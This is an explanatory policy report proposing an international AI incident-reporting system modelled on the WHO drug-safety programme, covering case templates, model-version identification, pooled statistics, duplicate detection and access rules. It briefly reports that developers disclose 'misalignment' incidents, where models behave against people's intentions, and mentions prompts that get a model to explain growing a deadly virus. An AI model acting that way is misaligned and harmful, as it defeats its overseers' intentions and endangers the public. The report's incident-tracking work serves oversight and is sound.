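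The template requires the model's name and version for each system that may have contributed. It also has optional fields for the system's autonomy, its connections to other software, its safeguards and how people were actually using it. It has no separate field for the instructions a company gives the model or for fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a particular job).

Requiring the version solves the main weakness of the OECD's format, but the farmer and the clinic do not know the version, and the template does not offer "unknown" as an answer in that field. A strict office would have to reject their report. It would be better to accept the first report with the version marked "unknown" and require the companies to supply it afterwards.

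The template also works better for recording breakdowns than bad advice. It defines the end of an incident as the date the system returned to normal functioning. The pesticide service was functioning normally when it gave the wrong dose, and may still be giving that dose.

### Labels for causes and labels for harms

Analysts can sort recorded cases by what went wrong or by who was hurt. Sidhu and colleagues compare several taxonomies (sets of categories) for each approach.

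The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy describes the causes of an incident by recording what the AI system was for, what technology it used and which technical fault led to the incident. It marks each label as known or potential. A simpler causal taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) covers who or what caused the problem, whether it was intentional and when it arose.

Other taxonomies classify the harm. One from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates tangible harm, such as an injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has happened from harm that may happen. A second, from MIT, divides risks into seven broad areas, with 24 subdivisions in total.

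The farmer's case could have labels from all four. An agriculture ministry would look for other physical injuries, whereas a developer would look for other cases in which a model misread a number on a web page. The two sets of labels don't conflict. The AI Incident Database, whose incident numbers had passed 1,690 by September 2026, hosts several taxonomies for this reason, although Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

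Analysts can also add new labels to old records, which they will have to do as the technology changes. Most of today's incidents would fall under "other" in a taxonomy designed around the AI methods of 2015.

Conflicting definitions do more damage because they determine whether a record exists at all. California's law did not cover the Hugging Face hack, but OpenAI notified the authorities in the EU, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. If California and the EU pooled their reports, the hack would appear only in the EU's. Relabelling would not supply the missing report, which nobody had to send. Definitions also create legal duties, and a company can't meet two incompatible duties by attaching two labels to one report.

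Countries would also have to agree on how to count incidents. In drug safety, each report normally concerns one patient. If the advice service gave the same wrong dose to 1,000 farmers, one country might file a single incident with 1,000 victims and another might file 1,000 incidents, so their totals would not be comparable. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the unsettled problems.

Countries can add whatever labels they like to their taxonomies, but they also need at least one set in common, as the drug system has with MedDRA. If one country labels only causes and another labels only harms, a computer can't match their cases.

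### Which AI system was it?

A doctor can copy a brand name from a box, and WHODrug links that name to the ingredient. The farmer has only a telephone number, which doesn't identify the model version, instructions, tools, safeguards or fine-tuning behind it.

Existing formats differ in how much of this they collect. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's draft template focuses on identifying the product by its number in an EU database, serial or batch number, and software version. CSET would also collect developers' technical documents about their models and data. The OECD puts more weight on where and how people use the system. These differences partly reflect disagreement about whether a report should explain an incident or only show that it needs investigation.

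Countries exchanging cases need to know who has each piece of information. The table assumes that the service uses a model that runs on the developer's computers.

| Information | User or clinic | Company running the service | Model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury and what happened afterwards | Yes | Only if someone tells it | Only if someone tells it |
| Service name and time of the exchange | Yes | Yes | Time only, in most cases |
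| Model name | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Exact version that answered | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Company's instructions to the model | No | Yes | If it kept the logs |
| Connected tools | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Safeguards added by the service | No | Yes | No |
| Safeguards on the developer's side | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | No | If it ordered the work | If it did the work |

The only information that must come from the developer is what safeguards it had in place at the time and, in many cases, the exact version of the model. A service may request a model by a general name while the developer changes which version that name refers to. If the service company runs an openly released model on its own computers, it has the exact file.

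A dictionary like WHODrug could help with the rest. It could give each model version a code, with a second part for fine-tuned variants and a third for the services that use them. It would also need dates, because an advice service can switch models overnight and keep its telephone number. The most useful thing the farmer can report is therefore the exact time of the call, which the companies can use to look up everything else.

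Companies can fill gaps in a report only if they kept the records. Sidhu and colleagues recommend logging inputs, outputs and version identifiers, and keeping a dated history of fine-tuning and of changes to safeguards and tools. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days and a clinic's report arrives after 60, nobody will be able to fill the gaps. Longer storage increases the risk to privacy, since people have recovered personal details from supposedly anonymous data.

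A company may also refuse to reveal its instructions to the model because competitors could copy them. It could instead supply a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text. Two cases with the same fingerprint would involve the same instructions, and nobody outside the company would have to read them. The method is crude, since changing a single comma produces a different fingerprint.

The developer's interest in the answers is a harder problem. If the developer reports that the faulty version is no longer in use, a foreign ministry usually cannot check. The service's logs can sometimes confirm the version, which is one reason to collect the information from both companies.

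Developers are meanwhile creating their own formats. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reported that OpenAI had introduced one in September 2026 for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, and had disclosed six more incidents. If each developer uses its own format, national centres will have to translate between them before they can compare cases.

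### A case record for the farmer's poisoning

The record below shows what a clinic and the agriculture ministry might know a week after the farmer fell ill. All the details are invented. The last two fields concern the pre-deployment evaluation. Neither the OECD's framework nor the template by Sidhu and colleagues has a field for this.

| Field | Entry | Who could complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Report type | Initial | |
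| Person harmed | Farmer, about 45 (estimated) | |
| Reporter | Nurse at a district clinic | |
| Event | Pesticide poisoning, two nights in hospital | |
| Time of the advice | 3 June 2026, about 7 a.m. (estimated) | Service company |
| Service and language | Telephone advice line for farmers, local language | |
| What the system did | Recommended ten times the correct dose, as the farmer remembers it | Service company, from its log |
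| Model name and version | **Missing** | Service company and developer |
| Instructions to the model | **Missing** | Service company |
| Connected tools | Web search; pages consulted **missing** | Service company |
| Safeguards | **Missing** | Both companies |
| Fine-tuning | **Missing** | Service company or developer |
| Evaluation on which the ministry relied | Evaluating institute's test of advice on chemicals, January 2026, in English | |
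| Did the service use the version that the institute tested? | **Unknown** | Developer |

With a title and a copy of the clinic's notes, this record could meet all seven of the OECD's mandatory criteria, but another ministry still couldn't tell from it whether its own farmers were using the same system. Two telephone calls, one to the service company and one to the developer, might provide the missing information.

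A completeness score could show which records need those calls. *Vigi4Eudra-score* has already adapted vigiGrade to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of drug reactions, so the method can work in more than one database. For AI, suppose for illustration that a missing version multiplied the score by 0.5 and that missing instructions, safeguards and fine-tuning each multiplied it by 0.7. The farmer's record would score 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.17, even if everything else were complete. Bergvall and colleagues limited their score to items that most reports can be expected to contain, and a user's first report will almost never contain the version. An AI score would therefore be fairer if the office gave the companies time to reply before calculating it.

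The ministry would fill in the evaluation fields, since the farmer and the nurse have probably never heard of the institute. This information would be available from the first day, when the model's version is still missing. If nine other ministries had approved services based on the same evaluation, each could search for the evaluation by name, find the farmer's case and ask its own service company which version of the model it was running.

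## Pooling national reports and controlling access to them

The nine other ministries could find the farmer's case only if its record were somewhere they could all search. A shared database would allow this with one connection per country. If countries instead sent every new case directly to each other, ten countries would need 45 separate arrangements and 170 would need more than 14,000, which would soon become unmanageable.

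### Why small countries gain most

Suppose an AI system seriously harms one user per million user-months (a user-month is one person using the system for one month), and people report one case in ten. A country with 200,000 users has 2.4 million user-months a year, so it can expect 2.4 cases of harm and 0.24 reports a year.

| Users | Expected cases a year | Expected reports a year | Chance of at least three reports |
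|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (one small country) | 2.4 | 0.24 | 0.2% |
| 2 million (ten such countries) | 24 | 2.4 | 43% |
| 50 million (a large pool) | 600 | 60 | Almost 100% |

If a country expects λ reports, its chance of receiving at least three is

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2).

The threshold of three reports is arbitrary, but officials could easily dismiss a single report as a coincidence. The small country would receive its third report after twelve and a half years on average, while the large pool would receive its third after about 18 days.

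The calculation assumes that cases are independent, that the rates of harm and reporting are the same everywhere, and that everybody uses the same system all year. These assumptions will often fail for AI. If the developer replaces the model after six months, the small country's chance of seeing three reports falls to about 0.03%. If only one in twenty of the pool's users has the combination of model, instructions and tools that causes the harm, the pool can expect 3 reports a year instead of 60. Pooling matters most for harms that are rare and scattered, because a service that gives hundreds of farmers the same wrong dose in one week could produce enough reports for a small country to notice without help.

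Large countries have less to gain from pooling. A country with 40 million of the pool's 50 million users would expect 48 reports a year from its own population, so it would need another reason to take part, such as early warning of a fault that appears first in a language few of its citizens speak.

### How reports reach the shared database

A national centre can join the WHO programme without building its own software. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre gives members VigiFlow for entering, storing and structuring case reports, and VigiLyze for searching and analysing them. For a country like Belize, writing equivalent software could easily cost more than running the rest of the centre.

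According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC)'s *VigiBase Custom Searches*, members must send their reports at least quarterly, and UMC updates VigiBase twice a week. Most of the possible delay therefore occurs before countries send their reports. A national centre that sends one batch at the end of each quarter could hold a report received on 1 July until the end of September.

A three-month delay in sharing reports matters little for a drug that has been on sale for ten years, but an AI developer might replace its model twice in those three months. Members of an AI database would therefore need to send each record as soon as they had entered it.

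### One patient, several reports

A single case can enter VigiBase more than once. Suppose the doctor who treated the woman with jaundice reports her case to the national centre and also tells the manufacturer, which files its own report. The doctor then describes the case in a medical journal, and three other companies that sell tablets with the same ingredient each find the article and report it. VigiBase may now show five patients with jaundice when there was only one.

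Duplicate reports can create a false alarm or draw attention away from a real one. They can also mislead the specialists who read them, since five accounts of the same case can look like strong evidence. But removing duplicates carelessly can discard genuine cases. A vaccination campaign may produce dozens of reports about healthy children of the same age who had a fever on the same day, and all of them may be separate cases.

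Panajotovikj and Mestres compared reports on nine items, including the drug, the reaction, the date, and the patient's age and sex. They treated two reports as duplicates if every item matched, or if the only difference was one missing entry or one wrong character in certain fields. Removing the duplicates cut VigiBase by about 7%, to 39.5 million reports, and the main American drug database by about 23%, from 26.3 million to 20.3 million.

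One study found that 54.7% of the reports in the American database were also in VigiBase. An analyst who added the two together would count about 11 million reports twice. The same mistake is easy to make with AI incidents, because several public databases draw on the same news stories.

### UMC's newer method for finding duplicates

For routine duplicate detection, UMC uses a statistical method rather than the simple matching rules above. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement for the version UMC had used for more than ten years. The researchers all work at UMC, so the organisation was testing its own software.

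The number of comparisons is enormous, since 27 million drug reports form about 360 trillion pairs. The software considers a pair only if the two reports share an active ingredient and have reactions in the same broad part of the body. It then compares the patients' age and sex, the drugs, the reactions and the dates, and gives each comparison a number. It combines them into a score,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

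where the x's are the comparisons, the w's say how much each one counts, and b is a constant that sets how much evidence is enough. A pair with a positive score is a suspected duplicate. The software learned the weights from pairs that people had already labelled, with separate weights for drugs and vaccines. Because the score is a simple sum, staff can see which details made two reports look alike.

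A match on a rare detail is stronger evidence that two reports describe the same case than a match on a common one. Suppose a malaria medicine appears in a share p of all reports. Leaving errors aside, two reports of the same case will both mention it with probability p, and two unrelated reports will both mention it with probability p². A match is therefore 1/p times as likely if the reports describe the same case as if they are unrelated.

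The older version of the software calculated p from reports worldwide. In an invented example, the medicine appears in 1 of every 10,000 reports worldwide, so a match multiplies the odds of a duplicate by 10,000. But in a country with a lot of malaria, it appears in 1 of every 20 reports, and the correct factor is only 20. The older version would treat many unrelated patients in that country as the same person. The newer version uses a country's own frequencies when both reports come from that country.

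The software also reads dates in a report's free text and counts dates a few days apart as a partial match. Some reports include the identification number of an earlier version of the same case, which is strong evidence of a duplicate, but the software could link only about 65,000 pairs of reports in VigiBase this way.

Barrett and colleagues tested each method on random pairs of reports until it had flagged 100 as duplicates, and a doctor on the team checked those 100. They also measured how many known duplicates each method found in UMC's examples and in examples from regulators and drug-safety centres in four countries.

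| | Older method, drugs | Newer method, drugs | Newer method, vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged pairs that were real duplicates | 41% | 54% | 92% |
| Known duplicates found, depending on the test set | 24–53% | 40–86% | 80–85% |

The improvement was largest in two African countries. One had 19,042 reports in VigiBase. The older method would have removed 5,679 of them as duplicates, while the newer one would remove 286. When the doctor checked 15 of the older method's flagged pairs from each country, none was a real duplicate. Fifteen is a small sample, but the older method would probably have removed almost a third of that country's reports by mistake.

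The newer method is still wrong about nearly half of the drug pairs it flags, partly because of privacy protections. VigiBase no longer holds patients' initials, and national centres often remove other details before sharing a report. Barrett and colleagues point out that even a person could not recognise every duplicate from what remains.

An AI database would have the same problem. The clinic, the service company, the developer and a newspaper might all report the farmer's poisoning, each with different details. If the advice service gave each conversation a random number and texted it to the farmer, everyone could put that number on their reports, and it would reveal nothing about the farmer. Without such a number, the software would have to distinguish one farmer reported four times from four farmers who received the same bad advice.

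### Few reports from Africa

The earlier figure of 60 reports a year depends on people reporting harm equally often everywhere, but drug reporting varies widely between regions. Excluding reports about COVID-19 vaccines, Panajotovikj and Mestres found that, among WHO's regions, the Americas supplied 43.7% of VigiBase's reports, Europe 26.7% and the Western Pacific 21.1%. South-East Asia supplied 4.1%, the Eastern Mediterranean 2.9% and Africa 1.6%, although well over a tenth of the world's people live in the African region. Low- and middle-income countries supply 15% of the data, according to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *VigiBase Extract Case Level*.

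A large pool can therefore miss a harm that affects only some of its members. Suppose a model misreads numbers in several African languages spoken by 5 million of the pool's 50 million users. At the earlier rate of harm, 60 of them would be hurt each year. If people there reported one case in ten, the pool would receive 6 reports a year. If they reported one in a hundred, it would receive an average of 0.6. Reports from the other 45 million users would not help, because the fault does not affect them.

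Adding members would not supply the missing reports, because most countries have already joined the WHO programme. Those reports have to come from clinics and farmers, who need somewhere to send them. An AI pool would start with an even larger gap if most of its reports came from developers, who are unlikely to hear about harm that people describe only to a local company in a local language.

### Who can see the reports

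UMC gives different groups different amounts of detail:

| User | What they can see | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| National centres | VigiBase, through UMC's search software | Free, as are custom searches that the software cannot perform |
| Researchers, drug companies and other qualified professionals | Individual cases without the written account, medical history or test results, and with an age group and region in place of the exact age and country | A fee for each search or an annual licence |
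| The public | Totals by ingredient, continent and age group | Free on the VigiAccess website |

Researchers and companies must show their qualifications or pass an evaluation before UMC gives them case data. UMC restricts access partly because of privacy law and partly because the agreements among the programme's members bar it from telling outsiders which country a case came from. This probably makes governments more willing to contribute, since a ministry can report an embarrassing case without attracting publicity abroad.

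Without the written account, outsiders can notice a pattern but often cannot check whether it is real. In the joint-pain example, specialists set aside two cases because the patients drank heavily. A university researcher with a licence would see those cases as ordinary reports of liver injury, since the drinking would probably appear only in the account or the medical history.

The public totals are even easier to misread. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *VigiAccess API* warns that people cannot use the totals to compare the safety of two medicines, because they do not show how many patients took each one. A public count of incidents for each AI model would have the same weakness, and newspapers would almost certainly use it to rank the models.

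### The EU's legal duty to send its reports

Most of the WHO programme depends on national centres doing what they agreed to do when they joined. In the European Union, however, Article 28c of Regulation 726/2004 requires the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to make all reports of suspected reactions in the EU promptly available to WHO. EMA has sent these reports to Uppsala from EudraVigilance, the EU's database, since 2017, according to EMA's *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO*.

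The duty to send reports does not override data protection. EMA and UMC set out the conditions for sharing reports in an exchange of letters, which they updated in 2020 to match EU law on personal data and EudraVigilance's access policy. Reviews begun in 2022 and 2024 left the conditions unchanged. The arrangement gives UMC a legal basis for receiving the data, and EMA does not have to decide case by case what it may share.

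Such an agreement may need to give the agency that pools the reports details that are withheld from the public, such as a case's worldwide identification number. Many organisations begin this number with a country code, which could reveal where the patient lives, so under an EMA policy on access to EudraVigilance (2019), the public website shows a local report number instead. UMC's duplicate-detection software relies on the same country codes to avoid linking two unrelated reports that happen to have the same number.

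The EU's AI Act, as described earlier, does not require the AI Office to pass reports to an international body in this way. Since the Office already receives reports about the most powerful models, a short provision modelled on Article 28c could help other countries more than a new reporting duty would. Legislators would have to decide what the Office should remove before passing reports on, since they may contain security details of a kind not found in drug reports.

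### A dictionary that pays for the database

UMC pays for the software, the staff and the free access for poorer countries mostly with income from WHODrug, the dictionary that links brand names to ingredients, according to WHO's *Uppsala Reports*. It also charges researchers and companies for VigiBase data, but sets those fees to recover its costs and gives universities and other eligible non-profits a discount.

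This works because drug companies have a use for the dictionary whether or not they care about the database, so UMC can give national centres what they need without charging them. A possible weakness is that the companies whose products UMC monitors are also its customers, although having many buyers makes it less dependent on any one of them.

An AI body might one day sell a similar dictionary of model versions. Companies would have little reason to buy it until regulators required them to use its codes, so governments would probably have to fund it for the first several years.

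### Public databases of AI incidents

Several organisations already collect AI incidents, but their sources are very different from VigiBase's.

| Collection | Source of its cases | Size | Who sorts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Mostly news reports that editors find or the public submits | More than 1,690 incident numbers in September 2026 | Human editors |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | News articles | About 17,000 incidents and hazards in September 2026 | Language models |
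| MIT AI Incident Tracker | AI Incident Database | No cases of its own | Language models |

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository is another independent collection that relies heavily on press coverage. Because it includes controversies, some of its entries involve no clear injury or loss.

The OECD's total is about ten times the AI Incident Database's, but the two databases count different things. The OECD's monitor takes its articles from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models classify stories as describing an incident, a hazard that could plausibly lead to one, or neither, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A hazard can be just a warning. In September 2026, entries on the monitor's live page, the OECD's *AIM*, included a speech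 by China's security minister about foreign spies and a television interview with the head of Anthropic.

The monitor also has duplicates. It adds articles to an event for only four days, so later ones are likely to appear as a new event. On 12 September 2026, it listed one entry about the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI calling for slower AI development and another about them agreeing to slow it down. Both probably came from the same announcement.

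Editors at the AI Incident Database work more slowly and search for cases themselves. Between May and July 2026 they added 148 incidents, including a large group from Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that he found the Kosovo cases after reports of manipulated videos around an election led him to search the local press and work backwards through older stories. They did not reflect a wave of AI harm there. In an earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), he described similar searches of news and fact-checking sites elsewhere in the Balkans. If one editor can find that many cases by searching a small country's press, countries whose press nobody has searched probably have many too.

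Trends in these databases are hard to interpret for the same reason. In *TIME*, Booth (2026) reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The OECD's monitor shows that media coverage of AI incidents is growing but makes up a falling share of all AI news. Without user numbers, neither trend shows whether the average user has become more likely to suffer harm.

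The MIT tracker adds labels to cases that the AI Incident Database has already collected, so counting both would count those cases twice. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts and several language models rated the same 10 incidents. The experts' agreement on how severe the harm was reached only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which suggests that a simple severity rating is not a reliable way to decide which of a pool's reports to read first. After the team improved the models' instructions, the best model agreed with the experts' joint verdict at least as closely as the experts had agreed with each other. The team tested those improvements on the same 10 incidents, so the result may not hold for others.

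The farmer's poisoning would probably not appear in any of these collections, because journalists would not normally hear about it. Most drug reports, by contrast, come from doctors, patients and companies.

### Why governments do not yet contribute

No international pool of AI incidents appears to receive regular reports from governments. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor, which would bring in some official information, but this falls far short of quarterly case reports from national centres.

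Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, expected companies and governments to build their own collections and share them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) admits that after eight years this has not happened as he hoped. He thinks companies are afraid of lawsuits. A victim's lawyer would ask a court to make a company hand over its detailed internal account of how a product hurt someone, and American juries have begun to hold technology companies liable for harmful products. In March 2026, a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay damages in a case about social media addiction, and about two thousand similar cases were waiting.

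Governments face a political problem in collecting evidence of AI harm, because it may increase the liability of powerful companies. They have much more experience with software security, where they have long shared lists of known weaknesses and most companies accept that this sharing benefits everyone. McGregor therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents and add other harms once they have the staff and systems. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the main terms and prepare for federal incident reporting.

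Starting with security is probably the quickest way to get governments to share reports. It would help with cases such as the hack of Hugging Face, but not with the farmer's case, because nobody attacked the advice service. A system set up for security first could also have fields and a membership that suit ordinary injuries poorly. For example, a small agriculture ministry has no cybersecurity team to receive the alerts.

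### Conversations, trade secrets and dangerous details

VigiBase's managers can leave the patient's story out of the data they share with outsiders because the codes for the drug and the reaction still provide much of the evidence. In an AI case, the evidence is often the conversation itself, which may also contain the user's name, illness, debts or marriage problems. Even with the name removed, the user may be identifiable if, for example, they were the only farmer in the district who went to hospital that week.

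The conversation could stay with the national centre or the company, and the shared database could hold a coded summary and a note of who has the original. A specialist who needed the exact words could ask for them. This protects users well, but it is slow, and the company must still have the logs when the request arrives.

Trade secrets are easier to deal with because the database's host could store only fingerprints of companies' instructions and tell two ministries when their cases match.

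Some reports are dangerous to share in full. A report might, for example, include a prompt that makes a model explain how to grow a deadly virus. Other countries would want to know about the problem, but anyone who read the full report could use the prompt. If 170 national centres each held a copy, a thief could get it by breaking into the least secure one.

Security researchers usually tell the developer about a fault first and publish after it has had time to fix it. A shared database of AI harms could work similarly. It would tell every member at once which model and version was affected, but give the exact prompt only to the developer and a few institutes with secure systems. This fails for openly released models, because others run copies on computers the developer does not control. Every company running a copy would have to add its own filter, and would struggle to test it without knowing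 what it should block.

Sharing also changes a report's purpose. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the American standards agency, distinguishes a formal report to a government body from the continuing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. A pool like VigiBase makes formal reports part of that exchange. A company that reported an incident confidentially to California might object if people in another country could read its report, and officials might not have the legal power to send it. The EU settled this for medicines by writing the transfer into law and agreeing the conditions with UMC.

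### Who could run an AI database

The OECD already has an incident monitor, a common reporting format and a group of experts who have worked on both. Perset and colleagues designed the format so that countries could report in the same way and still respond according to their own policies, as in the drug system. But most OECD members are rich countries and none is in Africa, so the countries most likely to rely on someone else's evaluation would send their evidence to an organisation in which they have no vote.

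The public institutes that test AI models have their own network, which started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. As the new name suggests, it concentrates on how to test models, and collecting reports of harm would add considerably to its work.

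The network's members understand the models better than any other public bodies and could handle dangerous details, but they also have a conflict of interest. If an institute tested a model and missed a fault, reports of harm from that fault would be evidence of its mistake, and the institute would be among those deciding who could read them. Most states that would rely on the network are not members and would have to trust it not to withhold such reports.

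A United Nations body would give every country a seat, and governments are used to sending data to UN agencies, but it might be slow to agree on anything embarrassing to a powerful member. Most of the leading AI developers are American, and the United States did not attend the 2026 World Health Assembly. If it also stayed out of a UN database for AI, the other members could still pool their reports, but they would have trouble getting model versions and other technical details from the companies. Universal membership would also make dangerous information harder to contain.

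An independent foundation could be quicker, and companies might be more open with it because it would have no power to punish anyone, as pilots are with the NASA system that Wei and Heim studied. Funding is the obvious difficulty. In January 2026 the non-profit that runs the AI Incident Database appealed for sponsors after its hosting costs jumped. In one month, people and programs had downloaded enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times.

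UMC is a foundation too, but its agreement with WHO and Sweden gives it a mandate that a private project lacks, and a health ministry that sends it data is taking part in a WHO programme. The same division of work seems the most promising for AI. A foundation could run the database day to day, using the OECD's format but requiring the model's name and version. A UN body could provide the mandate and make sure that states relying on the database had seats on the board. The institutes' network could advise on dangerous cases without controlling access to the rest.

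This would be harder to set up than any single host, because three organisations would have to agree on their roles and one government would have to act as Sweden did and host the foundation. Ten countries that rely on the same institute's evaluations could start smaller by pooling their cases now, under a written agreement and with shared software. If each had 200,000 users, the chance of seeing at least three reports of the rare harm in a year would rise from 0.2% for one country alone to 43% for the ten together.

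## Finding unusual patterns in the pooled reports

Nobody can read all 40 million reports in VigiBase, so a pattern that appears in only three of them is easy to overlook. Ranking products by their number of reports would mostly put the most popular ones at the top. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) therefore searches for disproportionality, where a product and an event appear together in reports more often than expected from their separate frequencies.

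### Observed and expected reports

Suppose a database holds 10 million reports. Of these, 20,000 name a certain drug, 5,000 name liver failure, and 40 name both. Liver failure appears in 1 of every 2,000 reports overall, so if it had no connection with the drug, it should appear in about 10 of the drug's 20,000 reports. This is the expected count, E:

E = (reports naming the drug × reports naming the event) / all reports

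E = (20,000 × 5,000) / 10,000,000 = 10

The observed count, O, is 40. UMC compares the two counts with a measure called the information component (IC):

IC = log₂((O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)) = log₂(40.5 / 10.5) ≈ 1.95

Because the logarithm has base 2, an IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means about twice as many, and 2 means about four times as many.

The 0.5 terms make little difference here, since the IC would be 2 without them, but they matter when the expected count is tiny. If a rare drug and a rare event have an expected count of 0.01, a single report is 100 times the expected number. Without the 0.5 terms, the IC for that pair would be 6.6, far above that of the drug with 40 cases of liver failure. With them, it is log₂(1.5 / 0.51), or about 1.6. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls a score towards zero when there is little evidence.

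An IC of 1.6 is still too high for one report that could easily be a coincidence. UMC therefore also calculates a 95% interval for the IC and uses its lower end for screening. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of a group of diabetes drugs, gives a convenient approximation:

lower bound ≈ IC − 3.3 / √(O + 0.5) − 2 / (O + 0.5)^1.5

For the 40 cases of liver failure, the lower bound is about 1.42, above the usual threshold of zero. For the single report, it is about −2.2. By this approximation, it takes at least three reports to pass the threshold, however small the expected count is.

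### Why a high score is not a risk

Many researchers use the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) instead. It divides the event's share of the drug's reports by its share of all other reports:

PRR = (40 / 20,000) / (4,960 / 9,980,000) ≈ 4.0

A common rule flags a drug-reaction pair if it has at least three reports, a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of at least 2, and a chi-square value of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. *Neurotoxicity associated with ALK inhibitors* applies this rule to lung cancer drugs.

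The PRR and IC are calculated from reports alone, without the number of people who took the drug, so a PRR of 4.0 does not show that the drug makes liver failure four times as likely. The 40 reported cases would amount to 1 in 2,500 patients if 100,000 people took the drug, or 1 in 2.5 million if 100 million did. The PRR would be 4.0 and the IC 1.95 in both cases.

Raw counts are even worse for comparing products. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on a veterinary study, cites 727 reports of reactions in people to the painkiller paracetamol in 2024 and 10 to meloxicam, another painkiller, probably because many more people take paracetamol. Disproportionality partly makes up for not knowing how many people take each drug by comparing the mix of events within each drug's reports. That makes it useful for deciding what to investigate, but it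 cannot show how often a harm occurs.

The mix of reports can also change for reasons unrelated to the harm. Suppose a television programme prompts 100,000 people to report headaches after taking the drug. The expected count for liver failure rises from 10 to about 59, and the IC falls from 1.95 to about −0.6, although the same 40 patients have liver failure.

### Publicity, lawsuits and masking

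*Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) shows how such distortions have affected VigiBase. Up to 1998, the database held one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, with 0.03 expected. In 1999 there were 42, with 0.4 expected. The vaccine had not changed, but a fraudulent study, since retracted, had claimed that it caused autism, and the news coverage led people to report cases. Reports of autism after other vaccines also became disproportionate.

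Lawsuits can also create misleading patterns. VigiBase contains 886 reports that link the cancer drug docetaxel to anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, when only 101 were expected. But 95% of them list the same seven complaints, including hair loss and "discomfort", a combination that appears in only six other reports in the database. Most arrived in 2018 and 2019, probably from a single court case. Without the reports that list all seven complaints, 67 remain, fewer than the 97 expected.

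Publicity and lawsuits create false alarms, but heavy reporting of a reaction with one drug can also hide a real signal for another, a problem called masking. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a well-known cause of rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, and now account for 43% of VigiBase's reports of it. Those reports raise the number of rhabdomyolysis reports expected for every other drug. By 2003 there were 15 reports of rhabdomyolysis with the antidepressant venlafaxine, fewer than the 23 expected, so the pattern did not stand out. After Fusaroli and colleagues removed the reports linking statins to rhabdomyolysis, 14 of the venlafaxine reports remained and the expected number fell to 6. Without this adjustment, the pattern did not appear until 2010, seven years later.

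Even a product unrelated to the harm can distort the comparison if it has enough reports. COVID-19 vaccines appear in 13.9% of VigiBase's reports, and Panajotovikj and Mestres left all of these out when they screened for disproportionality.

The people who take a drug may also differ from those who don't. People take insulin because they have diabetes, for example, and diabetes itself raises the risk of stroke. Insulin and stroke appear together in 167 reports, more than the 114 expected. But when Fusaroli and colleagues looked only at reports that gave diabetes as the reason for treatment, they found the pair in 81 reports, fewer than the 166 expected.

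### How often screening is right

*Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* (Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on 399 pairs of drugs and events in VigiBase. Earlier researchers had classified 165 of the pairs as true reactions and 234 as false ones. Screening with the lower bound of the IC missed 60 of the true reactions (36%) and wrongly flagged 16 of the false ones (7%). The true reactions came from product labels and published studies, so screening may do worse on harms that nobody has yet recognised.

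The result often depended on which reports were included. Repeating the analysis in seven ways, for example with only American reports or only serious cases, put about 60% of the drug-reaction pairs above the threshold in some analyses and below it in others. A researcher who wanted a particular answer could often have found an analysis that gave it. But true reactions were typically above the threshold in five of the seven analyses and false ones in none, so agreement between analyses is useful evidence.

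A few good reports can also matter more than the count. VigiBase holds 31 reports linking the asthma drug montelukast to photosensitivity, an abnormal reaction to sunlight. That is slightly fewer than the 37 expected. UMC still identified the link as a safety signal in 2009, when there were 16 cases from eight countries. In four of those cases, the reaction cleared up after the patient stopped the drug, and in two of the four it came back when the patient started again.

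### Ranking reports by more than their number

UMC's vigiRank method takes some of this extra evidence into account. For each pair of a drug and an event, it combines five things:

- whether the pair is disproportionate, in the whole database or in part of it
- how many reports are nearly complete, with a vigiGrade score of at least 0.9
- how many arrived in the last three years
- how many include a written account of the case
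- how many countries have more reports than expected

The software converts each item into points and adds them to a starting value of −3.45. Extra reports of the same kind earn less and less, which stops huge groups of reports from always coming first. A standard formula then turns the total, t, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

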